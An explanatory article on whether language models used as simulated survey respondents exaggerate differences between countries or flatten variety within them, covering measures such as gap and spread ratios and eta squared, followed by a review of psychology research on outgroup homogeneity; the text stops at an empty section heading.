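# Do language models caricature foreign cultures, flatten them, or both?

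## How a language model is asked to answer for a culture

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a question in the role of a person with a given profile, which states a country, an age, a sex, and perhaps an income or a religion. Social scientists use simulated respondents to try out survey questions before they pay for interviews, and companies use them to test product ideas. A group of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample. When the profiles name another country, the answers together describe that country's people, and the description can be wrong in two separate ways. It can make the country seem too different from other countries or too similar to them, and it can make the country's people seem too similar to one another.

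### One question and 500 Nigerians

One statement in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, is that men make better political leaders than women do. Respondents choose a number from 1 (agree strongly) to 4 (disagree strongly). The survey's notice *Nigeria* (2018) reports 1,237 interviews there in December 2017 and January 2018. In the raw count, published on the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue page *Men make better political leaders than women do (Q29)* (2024), 45.4% agreed strongly, 29.2% agreed, 16.3% disagreed and 7.9% disagreed strongly. Out of 500 Nigerians who gave an answer, that is about 230, 150, 80 and 40 people, respectively.

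Suppose a researcher writes 500 Nigerian profiles, gives each one to a model along with the question, and collects 500 numbers. These may match the 500 real answers on one measure but not on another.

Real and simulated answers can have similar means even when their distributions are very different. The mean for the real Nigerians is about 1.87. If the model returned "agree" for every profile, the simulated mean would be 2, which is close, but the simulated sample would have no equivalent of the 120 people who reject the statement or the 230 who strongly agree with it.

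The standard deviation shows this difference. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it comes to about 0.96 for the real answers and zero for the imaginary sample in which everybody agrees. The difference is easier to see on longer scales. On a ten-point question about life satisfaction, the World Database of Happiness, in *Study European/World Values Survey (2021)*, gives Nigerians a mean of 5.58 and a standard deviation of 2.70, and no number drew more than 12.5% of the answers. A sample split evenly between fives and sixes would have nearly the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5.

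Researchers calculate the standard deviation across people in one country to measure variety within it, or across country means to measure how far apart countries are. Dividing the model's standard deviation by the human one gives a spread ratio in the first case and a gap ratio in the second.

Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose three countries have real means of 2, 3 and 4. A model that estimates 2.5, 3 and 3.5 halves the differences between them, and a model that estimates 1, 3 and 5 doubles them, but both get a perfect correlation of 1. A high correlation therefore means that the model has the countries in roughly the right order and the differences between them in roughly the right proportion, but those differences could all be too small or too large.

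### Role-play and estimation

The 500 profiles are an example of role-play, the older way of asking. It goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), which introduced the term "silicon samples". For each participant in several large American surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory (ideology, party, race, sex, income, age) and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, continue the text. In one study, the text stopped where the speaker was about to list four words for Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the lists by real people and 61.2% of the lists by GPT-3.

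Their reasoning is worth spelling out, because almost all later work inherits it. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a fair sample of any electorate, so a model's unprompted answers will be skewed. Write B for a backstory and V for a vote or an opinion. The share of a population that holds V is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all backstories. A representative survey supplies P(B), the true mix of people. The model has to supply only P(V | B), how likely a person with that backstory is to hold V. The scheme corrects the mix, and it works as long as the model is right about each kind of person. Argyle and colleagues found good support for that in American politics, while warning that the method could not stand in for any specific individual. Whether a model is equally right about a Nigerian trader or an Indonesian student is a separate empirical question, and their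 data could not settle it.

Results since then are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which models reproduced some outcomes faithfully but distorted groups in others. It also describes a commercial success, a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes an open-ended reaction to a product, and software converts the text into a rating. Across 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability with which people repeat their own answers.

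Today's role-play prompts are more direct than an unfinished backstory. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gives the model a description of roughly 60 words and instructs it to "answer exactly as this person would" with a single number. One description is of a 68-year-old Australian man, a Roman Catholic who respects authority and generally trusts others. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, builds profiles from 20 facts about real European respondents, then has the model either speak as the respondent in the first person or predict in the third person what the respondent would reply. Either way, the model gives one answer for one person, and the researcher later combines the answers to represent a population.

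In estimation, the model predicts how a society would answer as a whole, without simulating individual members. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, ask the model to imagine a number of people from a society rating a behaviour, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The model then estimates their average rating. They ask each question five times and average the replies. A variant asks what share of the population would choose each option.

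An estimated average can show whether a model places countries too far apart or too close together, but not how much answers vary within each country. An estimated distribution can show both. Role-play can too, but only if the answers vary across profiles and repeated calls the way they vary across people.

That condition often fails. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on 100 items from American opinion surveys. They put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and 57% of the persona–question pairs they checked produced the same answer every time. They then pooled the answers of 100 personas and compared them with the real survey results. The total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match, was 0.46. Asking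 the model for the distribution in a single request, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22.

So the model can describe American disagreement fairly well when asked about the population, but fail to reproduce it when asked to answer as one persona at a time. Estimation isn't simply the better method, though, because it can exaggerate variety. Ziaei ran a similar comparison on GPT-4o with twelve countries. Within a country, role-played answers had on average 61% of the human standard deviation, while answers drawn from the model's stated distributions had 134%. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions about variety if they prompt it differently.

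Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, adds to the problem. Ziaei keeps it at zero in the main runs, so practically all the variety in the simulated answers comes from differences between profiles. Wang sets it at 0.7 and Jang and colleagues at 1.0, so the same profile can give different answers on different calls.

### The human yardsticks

Most of the answers from real people come from three surveys. The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and draws nationally representative samples, with a target of 1,200 people in all but the smallest countries. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, included 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*.

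The European Social Survey is narrower and more uniform. According to its *Prospectus* (2024), it has run every two years since 2002/03, 39 countries have joined at least once, and each aims for 1,500 respondents unless its population is small. Wang uses 42 questions from its eleventh round, covering 30 countries, and reports that the country means from two random halves of the human sample have a median correlation of 0.98. Sampling noise in the benchmark can therefore hardly explain a model's failure on this survey.

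*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 small matters, such as whether it is all right to flirt, sing or read a newspaper in a given place. No other survey covers everyday conduct as widely, but this one relies on convenience samples. About 70% of the respondents are students, and the average age is 28. As a check, Eriksson and colleagues compared the society averages on three value questions with those from representative surveys. The correlations were 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. These are respectable, but they also show that two human samples of the same societies can differ, so not every mismatch between a model's answers and a survey is the model's error.

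Respondents in the norms study answered one of 41 translated questionnaires, whereas the main prompts given to models in all three cross-national studies described above are in English.

Each of these surveys sorts people by country or society, and researchers use that grouping as a stand-in for culture. It is crude for a place as varied as Nigeria, but it compares well with the alternatives. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) measured how far World Values Survey answers shift between groups that differ in country, gender, age, education or income, and country made the largest difference. Its lead was widest over gender (0.85, on a scale where 0 means the two factors were even and 1 means country always made the larger difference) and narrowest over education (0.65).

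### How training proceeds

A language model begins as a text predictor. It learns from an enormous body of writing how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is after any given text. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", the odds reverse. A model with only this training, such as the original GPT-3, is called a base model. Because a base model continues documents, a researcher who wants a survey answer from it writes a document with a profile, a question and the word "Answer", and the model supplies the last line.

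Developers then add post-training, usually in stages:

- **Instruction tuning**, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on requests paired with good replies. It turns a continuer of documents into something that responds to questions.
- **Preference tuning** works from pairs of replies to the same request, where a judge has marked one as better. Training makes replies like the better one more probable. Direct preference optimisation does so straight from the pairs; an older method first trains a separate scoring model on the judgments and then rewards the language model for high scores.
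- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** sets tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result, and makes successful attempts more probable.

Language models are not all trained the same way. Among the small models that Jang and colleagues compare, the developers of Mistral 7B describe only supervised tuning, while those of Qwen2.5 also used direct preference optimisation. Some research groups train a finished model further on real survey answers.

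To find out what each training stage does, researchers need copies of the same model saved after each stage. Tulu 3, an openly released series built on Meta's Llama 3.1, provides these copies, and Ziaei puts the same survey questions to the base model and the three later versions. The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are closed, so outsiders can examine only the finished models. Evidence about the stages therefore comes largely from open models, and Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 both date from 2024. Ziaei's comparison also has a small flaw, because the base model gets the unfinished document while the later versions get a chat instruction. The first step from base to tuned model therefore changes the prompt as well as the training.

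### What "foreign" can mean for a model

A language model belongs to no nation, so no culture is foreign to it in the way that other nations' cultures are foreign to a person. Asking whether models misjudge foreign cultures as people do therefore requires a substitute for "foreign", and the literature contains two.

One measure of how foreign a culture is to a model is its distance from the default profile, the answers the model gives when the prompt names no culture. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked a model to answer as a typical human. They placed its answers on a well-known map of world values, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. In the study of everyday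 norms, the models' default answers were closest to how the same models portrayed the United States. By this measure, Ghana and Jordan are much more foreign to a model than France is.

The other substitute is thin coverage in the training text. By this measure, a country is foreign when little of that text comes from it or is about it. Wang attributes the Western tilt of default answers to training data and design choices that draw unevenly on the world's languages and regions. Researchers offer this explanation far more often than they test it. Ziaei, for example, calls it plausible for countries such as Nigeria but states that the study did not measure coverage.

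The two substitutes, distance from the default and text coverage, overlap for much of Africa but differ for some other countries. Abels and colleagues include Japan among their test cases because it lies at the outer edge of the values map, yet Japanese text is plentiful. Malta is presumably near the Catholic European default and has produced very little text. Models should do worse on Japan if distance matters, and worse on Malta if coverage does. Research in this area usually divides countries into Western and non-Western, which cannot show which of the two matters.

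## Differences between groups, variety within them, and how to tell them apart

Whether a model does worse on Japan or Malta depends on which error we measure: its error in the differences between countries or in the variety within them. The two errors need separate measures, but several popular statistics combine them.

### The measures

The gap ratio, b, is the standard deviation of the model's country averages on a question divided by the standard deviation of the real country averages. With two countries, it is the model's gap divided by the real gap. Eriksson and colleagues calculate it for each of their 150 scenarios and average the results.

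An error that shifts every country equally leaves b unchanged. As Hou and Wang (2026) show in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, the error in a difference between two groups is one group's error minus the other's, so equal errors cancel. Unequal errors can instead cancel in the overall average. In one of their examples, two equally large groups have real shares of 30% and 70%, and a model gives 50% for both. The overall share is correct, but the model shows no difference between the groups.

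Because b is a ratio of standard deviations, it also ignores which countries are high and which are low. Pattern accuracy measures this as the correlation, r, between the model's averages and the real ones across countries. The product r × b is a slope, which is how far the model's average typically moves for each point of real difference. GPT-5's mean scores in the norms study were 0.49 for b and 0.27 for r. A scenario with exactly those scores would have a slope of about 0.13, so a real difference of one point between two societies would typically appear as roughly an eighth of a point in the model's averages.

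The spread ratio, w, is the standard deviation of the model's answers within one country divided by that of the real answers there. Ziaei computes it separately for each question in each country, and notes that when w is 0.5, the model's answers have half the spread of the real ones but only a quarter of the variance (the standard deviation squared).

Variances have the convenient property that they add up. The total variance of everybody's answers equals the variance between the country averages plus the average variance within countries. The share explained, η² (eta squared), is the first part divided by the total:

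η² = between ÷ (between + within)

η² runs from 0, where country has no bearing on the answer, to 1, where country determines it completely. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculate η² for a model and for real people, and use the difference as an index of stereotyping. A related statistic, the standardised difference or Cohen's d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Both η² and d depend on the variety within groups as well as the gap between them, which causes most of the confusion.

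### A halved gap that looks like an exaggeration

Suppose two equally large countries average 4 and 6 on a 1–10 scale, each with a standard deviation of 2.5. Each average is one point from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between countries is 1. The variance within them is 2.5², or 6.25, which makes the total variance 7.25. So η² is 1 ÷ 7.25, or 14%, and d is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8.

Now a model simulates both countries. It answers 4 and 5 equally often for the first, and 5 and 6 equally often for the second. The averages are 4.5 and 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each country. The gap between the countries has halved (b = 0.5), and most of the variety within them is gone (w = 0.2). The variance between countries and the variance within them are now both 0.25, so η² is 50% and d is 2.

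The model shrank the national difference, although η² and d make it look as if a modest difference became enormous. Country predicts the simulated answers so well because nearly all the other variation between people has disappeared.

The general rule takes two lines. Dividing the explained part of the variance by the unexplained part gives

η² ÷ (1 − η²) = between ÷ within

Statisticians call this quotient f², and *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design* gives the same conversion in the other direction, η² = f² ÷ (1 + f²). A model whose averages are b times as widely spread has b² times the variance between countries, and one with a spread ratio of w has w² times the variance within them. So

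model's η² ÷ (1 − η²) = (b/w)² × real η² ÷ (1 − η²)

In the example, the real quotient is 1 ÷ 6.25, or 0.16. The ratio b/w is 2.5 and its square is 6.25, so the model's quotient is 0.16 × 6.25, or 1, which corresponds to an η² of 50%. Cohen's d is multiplied by b/w itself, so it rises from 0.8 to 2.

So η² rises whenever b is larger than w, even if both are far below 1. A rise in η² therefore does not show that the model widened the gap between the averages. A matching η² does not show that the model reproduced the gap and the spread either, because a model that halves both gets η² exactly right. When w is 0, even a tiny gap gives an η² of 1, and d requires dividing by zero. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) notes that an earlier study ran into this problem when its model gave the same response every time.

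The rule holds for any number of countries if the model and the survey give each country the same weight and w² is the ratio of the average variances. Ziaei reports the mean of many separate spread ratios, which is a slightly different number.

This problem occurs in practice. *Answering the persona, not the person* gives a model 31 facts about each of 14,000 Europeans, then uses regression to estimate how much of the variation in answers those facts explain. The groups here are people with the same profile rather than countries, but the arithmetic is the same. On interest in politics, the profile explained 21% of the variation in real answers and 44% in those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet the differences between profiles were smaller in Gemini's answers. With total human variance set to 1, the profile accounted for 0.208 among people and 0.100 in Gemini, which implies a b of about 0.7.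 Gemini answered "quite interested" 80% of the time, against 33% for the real respondents, so little variation was left beyond what the profile explained.

Across all 15 questions, the differences between profiles did grow. The study's averages imply a b of about 1.8 and a w of about 0.56 for Gemini, and a b of about 1.6 and a w of about 0.43 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini has the larger differences, but GPT-5-mini has the higher share explained (73% against 70%), so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders.

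Country by itself gives a third pattern. With the total variance of the human answers in the study set to 1, country accounts for 0.060 in the human answers and 0.037 in GPT-5-mini's. But the total variance of GPT-5-mini's answers is only 0.615, so country's share is about 6% in both cases. A researcher who checked only the share would miss that GPT-5-mini's national differences are too small.

Comparing whole distributions doesn't avoid the problem. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure how much each country's distribution of answers differs from the average across all countries, then divide the model's figure by the human one. They call a result above 100% caricature and one below 100% flattening. But narrow distributions can overlap less than wide ones even when their averages are closer together. The imaginary model above, which gives 4s and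 5s for one group and 5s and 6s for the other, would score several times the human divergence and be classed as caricature, even though it halves the gap between the averages.

### Which errors deserve the names

The table applies the definitions to the same two countries.

| Country averages | Standard deviation within each | b | w | η² | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 (real) | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 14% | faithful |
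| 3 and 7 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 39% | caricature |
| 4 and 6 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 39% | flattening |
| 3 and 7 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 72% | caricature and flattening |
| 3 and 7 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 25% | caricature, too much variety |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4% | gap too small |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% | gap too small, flattening |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% | gap too small, flattening |
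| 4.5 and 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2% | gap too small, too much variety |

Pure caricature and pure flattening both give an η² of 39%, so η² cannot distinguish them. The two can also occur together, and training that makes a model choose its most common answer even more often may change both ratios at once.

Caricature here means that the gap between two countries is too large in the true direction, and flattening means a spread ratio below 1. A gap that is too small is neither, because it makes two countries too alike, whereas flattening makes the people within one country too alike. The psychologists Charles Judd and Bernadette Park similarly separate exaggeration from lost variety when they divide errors in people's stereotypes into three kinds.

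Researchers on language models have not settled on this usage, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) checks averages and spread separately, and uses "flattening" for a sample with the right average but too narrow a spread. *Necessary for What?* (2026) acknowledges that meaning but applies the word to differences between groups that shrink toward zero; the typical model it tested kept about a fifth of the real difference. Chen and colleagues also use flattening to mean washed-out group differences. They report the opposite, which they call caricature, and their main evidence is a higher η². By the definitions above, a higher η² could equally indicate flattening.

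### Hard cases

The closer an average is to the end of a scale, the less the answers can vary. If a scale runs from L to U and the average is m, the variance cannot exceed (m − L) × (U − m). One World Values Survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). According to Ziaei, Kenyans average 3.44 with a standard deviation of 2.95, Nigerians 2.23 with 1.99, and Bangladeshis 2.31 with 1.73. A model that put the Kenyan average at 1.2 could have a standard deviation of at most 1.33, so its w could not exceed 0.45 (1.33/2.95). This low ratio would largely follow from the error in the average.

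*Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* corrects for this by dividing the variance by that same product. The result is 0.54 for Kenya, 0.41 for Nigeria and 0.30 for Bangladesh, so Kenya's higher average doesn't fully explain its greater variety. *Understanding variability* describes another remedy, which is to divide each standard deviation by its average before comparing groups. That suits quantities with a natural zero, but on a survey scale the result would change if somebody renumbered the options to run from 0 to 9.

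The correction fails when a model always gives the answer at one end of the scale. GPT-4o answered 1 to the question about wife-beating for every profile in every country, so b and w are both 0 and the corrected measure is zero divided by zero. These answers show only that the average is wrong and that the simulation contains no disagreement.

Bangladesh and Nigeria have almost the same average on this question, but real answers vary less in Bangladesh, so a narrower spread for simulated Bangladeshis than for simulated Nigerians need not be an error. Simulated people have to be compared with real people from the same country. Averaging over countries can also hide errors. If a model gave all three countries a standard deviation of 2.2, its spread ratios would be 0.75 for Kenya, 1.11 for Nigeria and 1.27 for Bangladesh, but their mean would be 1.04, close to the 1 of a perfect match.

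A model's answers can have the right amount of spread and still be noise. Random answers could reproduce the standard deviation of Nigerian answers without any connection between a profile and its answer. The base model in Ziaei's study may have a similar problem. Its spread ratio was 1.22, but it matched the individual's real answer only 50.3% of the time, while always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. Its overall distributions were still the closest to the human ones of any model tested, so it is good enough for estimating how many Nigerians hold a view, but not for finding out which Nigerians hold it.

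The reverse also happens, when too much of the variety within a country comes from the profiles. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, subtracting country's part of the variance leaves a within-country spread ratio of roughly 0.9 for Gemini and 0.8 for GPT-5-mini, but among people who share a profile the ratios were only 0.56 and 0.43. The models compensated for much of the missing individual variety by exaggerating the differences between profiles, such as those between people who value tradition and people who don't. Running GPT-5-mini again on the same profile added variation equal to only 12% of what the profile leaves unexplained among real people. A spread ratio for a whole country can therefore miss flattening that a narrower grouping reveals.

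If the model gives 7 and 3 where the real averages are 4 and 6, b is 2 and η² is 39%, the same as for the caricature in the table. But the model has reversed the countries, which is not caricature. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their score could stay the same if two countries swapped places. With many countries, the slope r × b is the better test. A slope above 1 means that the model, on average, overstates real differences in their true direction. If b is 1.5 but r is only 0.2, the slope is 0.3, and the model's differences are large but mostly in the wrong places.

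Finally, b depends on which countries are in the study. Suppose three countries have real averages of 4, 5 and 6 and the model gives 3, 5 and 7, so that b is 2. Add a fourth country with a real average of 1, for which the model gives 4, and b falls to 0.79. The model still exaggerates the differences among the first three countries, but it understates how unusual the fourth is, and a single ratio cannot capture both. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach different conclusions without either being in error, because they sampled different countries. The choice of questions matters just as much. Gemini's b for differences between profiles is about 0.7 on interest in politics and 2.3 on whether children should learn obedience.

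### What small samples do

Averages from small samples scatter by chance, which makes countries look further apart than they are:

variance of the observed averages = true variance between countries + (variance within countries ÷ people per country)

Suppose the true country averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual answers within each country have a standard deviation of 2.5. With 25 simulated respondents per country, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each country's average, which raises the standard deviation of the simulated averages to 0.71. A survey of 1,200 people per country has almost no such noise, so a perfectly faithful model would appear to have a b of about 1.4.

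Noise in the human data, by contrast, makes b too low. The norms study had a median of 54 ratings for each society and scenario. To correct for noise, Eriksson and colleagues randomly split each society's respondents into two halves and measured how the two sets of averages varied together. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so only real differences between societies contribute to this measure. The correction raised the four models' gap ratios from 0.43–0.49 to 0.47–0.54. Noise also weakens correlations, and a similar correction raised average pattern accuracy from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40. The models still do poorly on both measures after these corrections.

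Hou and Wang show that asking the same simulated people again reduces only the variation between runs. Variation from the choice of profiles falls only as the number of profiles grows, so collecting a thousand answers from ten profiles doesn't reduce the error from sampling only ten profiles.

Small groups inflate η² as well. If N answers were assigned to k countries at random, η² would average (k − 1) ÷ (N − 1) rather than zero. That is under 1% for 12 countries with 100 people each, but about 50% for 60 countries with two people each. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* therefore recommends corrected versions, ω² or ε², which subtract the amount expected by chance. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes the correction as typically small, which is true for experiments with a few large groups but not for 60 very small ones.

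Chen and colleagues' work on the World Values Survey may overstate the model's differences between countries because it simulates so few people from each. They simulate about 91 profiles per question across 63 countries, but take the human figures from the full survey of 91,774 people. Unless the analysis drops or merges the sparse countries, the model's η² for country would average about 69% even if country had no influence on its answers. Their confidence intervals do not remove this bias, because they come from resampling the same respondents, and the groups in each resample are just as small.

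The gap between the highest and lowest country is even more sensitive to noise, because it tends to select the countries with the largest errors in each direction. If the countries' averages differ only by normally distributed noise, the expected gap is 1.1 times the standard deviation of that noise for two countries, 3.1 times for ten and 4.6 times for sixty. With 25 respondents per country, as above, sixty identical countries would show a gap of about 2.3 points, more than the real difference in the worked example. A fair comparison draws a human sample with as many people in each country as the simulated one and calculates the same statistic on both.

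## How people misjudge the variety within other groups

People tend to see the members of other groups as more similar to one another than the members of their own. Psychologists call this outgroup homogeneity, and it is the human counterpart of a low spread ratio. According to Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011), more than 200 empirical studies have examined how much variety people perceive in groups.

Believing that a group's members are all alike affects how people treat them. Chappe and Brauer (2008), in *Les stéréotypes et la variabilité perçue dans les groupes*, give the example of a traveller who thinks a country's people are all the same and then meets a rude one. The traveller will probably expect the rest to be rude too. People also apply a stereotype more readily to an individual if they think that person's group is uniform.

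### The first experiments

George Quattrone and Edward Jones published one of the earliest experiments in 1980. As Chappe and Brauer describe it, participants learned what one member of a group had done and then predicted what the other members would do. They generalised from the one person to the group in every case, but more strongly when the group was not their own. The more alike a group's members are, the better one member's choice predicts what the others will do.

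Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart (1982) asked 90 members of sororities (women's societies at American universities) how alike the women were in their own sorority and in two others. The members saw their own sorority as more varied. Park and Rothbart also asked men and women to estimate what percentage of each sex had certain characteristics, some that fitted the stereotype of that sex and some that contradicted it. Both men and women gave more stereotyped estimates for the other sex.

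A later study is more informative about the size of the effect. Brauer (2001), in *Intergroup Perception in the Social Context*, recruited doctors, lawyers, waiters and hairdressers, 24 of each, in a German town. Each person judged their own occupation and two of the others on 16 traits, such as arrogant, creative or good at mental arithmetic. For each trait, they marked where the highest and lowest members of the occupation would fall on a scale. The distance between the two marks, averaged over the traits, could range from 0 to 28.

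Doctors gave hairdressers a distance of 12.9, so they thought hairdressers less varied than doctors (15.6) and less varied than hairdressers thought themselves (15.8). Researchers have used the term outgroup homogeneity for both differences, though neither measures how varied hairdressers really are.

Across the four occupations, people gave their own group an average of 16.2 and the other groups 15.2, about 6% less. In 1989, Brian Mullen and Li-tze Hu pooled earlier studies and also found a reliable but small difference, which was larger for real, lasting groups than for groups created in a laboratory. The difference might be larger still between hostile groups, but for a long time there was little evidence on them. Judd (1995) notes that nearly all the research had used "safe" groups, such as engineering and business students, with no strong conflict between them.

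### Dispersion and stereotypicality

In 1990, Park and Charles Judd compared several measures of perceived variety and found that they captured two largely unrelated things. One is dispersion, or how widely people think a group's members vary. The other is stereotypicality, or how many members they think fit the stereotype.

*Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996) describes the usual techniques for measuring how much variety people see in a group. One is to ask them for the group's range, as Brauer did. Some researchers ask for the range that contains the middle half of the group, not all of it.

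The other way is to have people draw an imagined histogram. They might distribute 100 members of a group over six options from "very introvert" to "very extrovert", or place stickers that each stand for a number of members. The researcher can then calculate a standard deviation, as with real survey answers, or the probability that two members picked at random fall under different options. To measure stereotypicality, researchers ask people to estimate what percentage of the group has each of several traits. People see the group as uniform if they give high percentages for stereotypical traits and low ones for traits that contradict the stereotype.

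Two people can imagine the same amount of variety in a group but disagree about what its members are typically like. Suppose a hairdresser imagines 100 hairdressers and puts 25 of them under "little creative", 50 under "somewhat creative" and 25 under "creative". A doctor places them one step higher, with 25 under "somewhat creative", 50 under "creative" and 25 under "very creative". Both histograms have a standard deviation of 0.71 steps, and in both the chance that two random hairdressers fall in different categories is 62.5%. But the hairdresser rates only 25% of them as creative or very creative, while the doctor rates 75% that way.

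The doctor sees the group as more stereotypical but no less varied. If the hairdresser is right, the doctor's mistake is in the average, so it could affect a gap ratio but not a spread ratio. Devos and colleagues similarly write that stereotypicality concerns a group's central tendency rather than its internal variability. A finding of outgroup homogeneity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

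A third technique is to ask people how varied a group is, on a scale from "almost all are alike" to "all are completely different". Their answers are only weakly related to dispersion or stereotypicality. Researchers kept adding techniques, and in 2007 a meta-analysis by Jennifer Boldry, Lowell Gaertner and Jeffrey Quinn compared eleven measures.

Participants can also find histograms hard to draw. Brauer's study asked them to fill five boxes from the bottom to show how many group members belonged in each. Many drew a horizontal line across all five boxes or filled in only one. Only 28 of the 93 people who completed the questionnaire gave usable answers, and two of those 28 were hairdressers. A single filled box usually meant that the participant had misunderstood the task, though it could be mistaken for a belief that everyone in the group is identical.

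### Perceived and actual variety

Judd, Ryan and Park (1991), in *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, asked random samples of each group's members to rate themselves. They then compared the variety in those ratings with the variety that insiders and outsiders had perceived. They measured how well each person's estimates correlated with the figures from the self-ratings, and whether the estimates were too high or too low.

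People were more sensitive to real differences in variety when they judged their own group, especially in how stereotypical it was. Outsiders also overestimated how stereotypical a group was, but people overestimated dispersion on some measures and underestimated it on others.

The clearest error was in people's estimates of how many group members fit the stereotype. People do tend to see other groups as less dispersed than their own, but it is much less certain whether they see those groups as less dispersed than they really are.

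The range task can make an accurate judgement look exaggerated. The most and least creative of all hairdressers are further apart than the most and least creative of 50 who fill in a questionnaire, so a person who correctly imagines the whole occupation would seem to exaggerate its variety if researchers used that sample's range as the standard. Self-ratings are an imperfect standard too, because two equally creative people may rate themselves differently.

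### Why other groups look alike

Patricia Linville, Gregory Fischer and Peter Salovey (1989) explained the effect through remembered examples. When asked about a group, people recall members they have met and judge how much those members differ. They usually know more members of their own group, and small samples often look too uniform. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the variance estimated from two acquaintances is below the true variance about 68% of the time, even with a formula that is correct on average. With 20 acquaintances, the estimate is too low about 54% of the time. People could therefore see other groups as more uniform than their own without prejudice or faulty reasoning.

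If this explanation is right, the effect should fade as people get to know the other group and disappear once they know both equally well. Linville and colleagues' own results fit this. They found outgroup homogeneity between age groups and nationalities, where people had little contact with the other group, but not between men and women.

Park and Judd, building on Park's earlier work with Rothbart, proposed that people remember particular members of a group and also keep a summary of the group, which includes its typical member and how much members vary. People judge other groups mainly from the summary, but when they judge their own, they also think of individuals, including themselves, which reminds them of exceptions.

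On this account, the effect should persist even when people know both groups equally well, because they still retrieve different information about each. Park and Rothbart's finding that men and women both show the effect supports this account, as does a 1988 experiment by Judd and Park in which two groups competed. Chappe and Brauer report that its participants remembered individual members of the rival group very well but still judged that group to be more uniform, which is hard to explain if judgements of variety come only from remembered examples.

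People may also see more variety in their own group because they divide it into more subgroups. Park, Ryan and Judd (1992), in *Role of Meaningful Subgroups in Explaining Differences in Perceived Variability*, asked business and engineering students to describe both fields. The students named more subgroups for their own field, and the number of subgroups helped to explain the difference in perceived variety. If this is right, learning about another group's subgroups should reduce the difference, but meeting more members of one subgroup should not.

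Alexander Haslam, Penny Oakes and John Turner instead attributed the asymmetry to the comparison people have in mind. We usually compare another group with our own, so we notice what its members have in common. We often think about our own group on its own, so we notice how we differ from one another. If people judge both groups side by side, both should seem more uniform and the asymmetry should disappear. In their account, familiarity matters only if it changes the comparison. A doctor who takes a job managing a hair salon would start to compare hairdressers with one another and notice more variety, but a doctor who merely met more hairdressers might not.

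Experiments by Haslam and colleagues support this, because people saw more variety in their own group when they judged it alone than when they judged it alongside another. Brauer's results are harder to reconcile with it. The effect appeared in his study even though the questionnaire's cover page announced questions about several occupations, including the participant's own, which gave people reason to compare them. But this isn't a decisive test, because about a third of the participants judged their own occupation before any other.

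This dispute has been hard to settle because studies use different measures, as research on men and women shows. Linville and colleagues had people distribute imaginary group members over a scale and found no outgroup homogeneity in either sex. Park and Rothbart asked for percentages and found it in both. Fabio Lorenzi-Cioldi counted how often participants confused two members of the same group when they tried to recall who had which traits, and found it only in men. Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues used a refined version of this kind of memory test and found outgroup homogeneity in both high-status and low-status groups.

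### Do minorities see themselves as more uniform?

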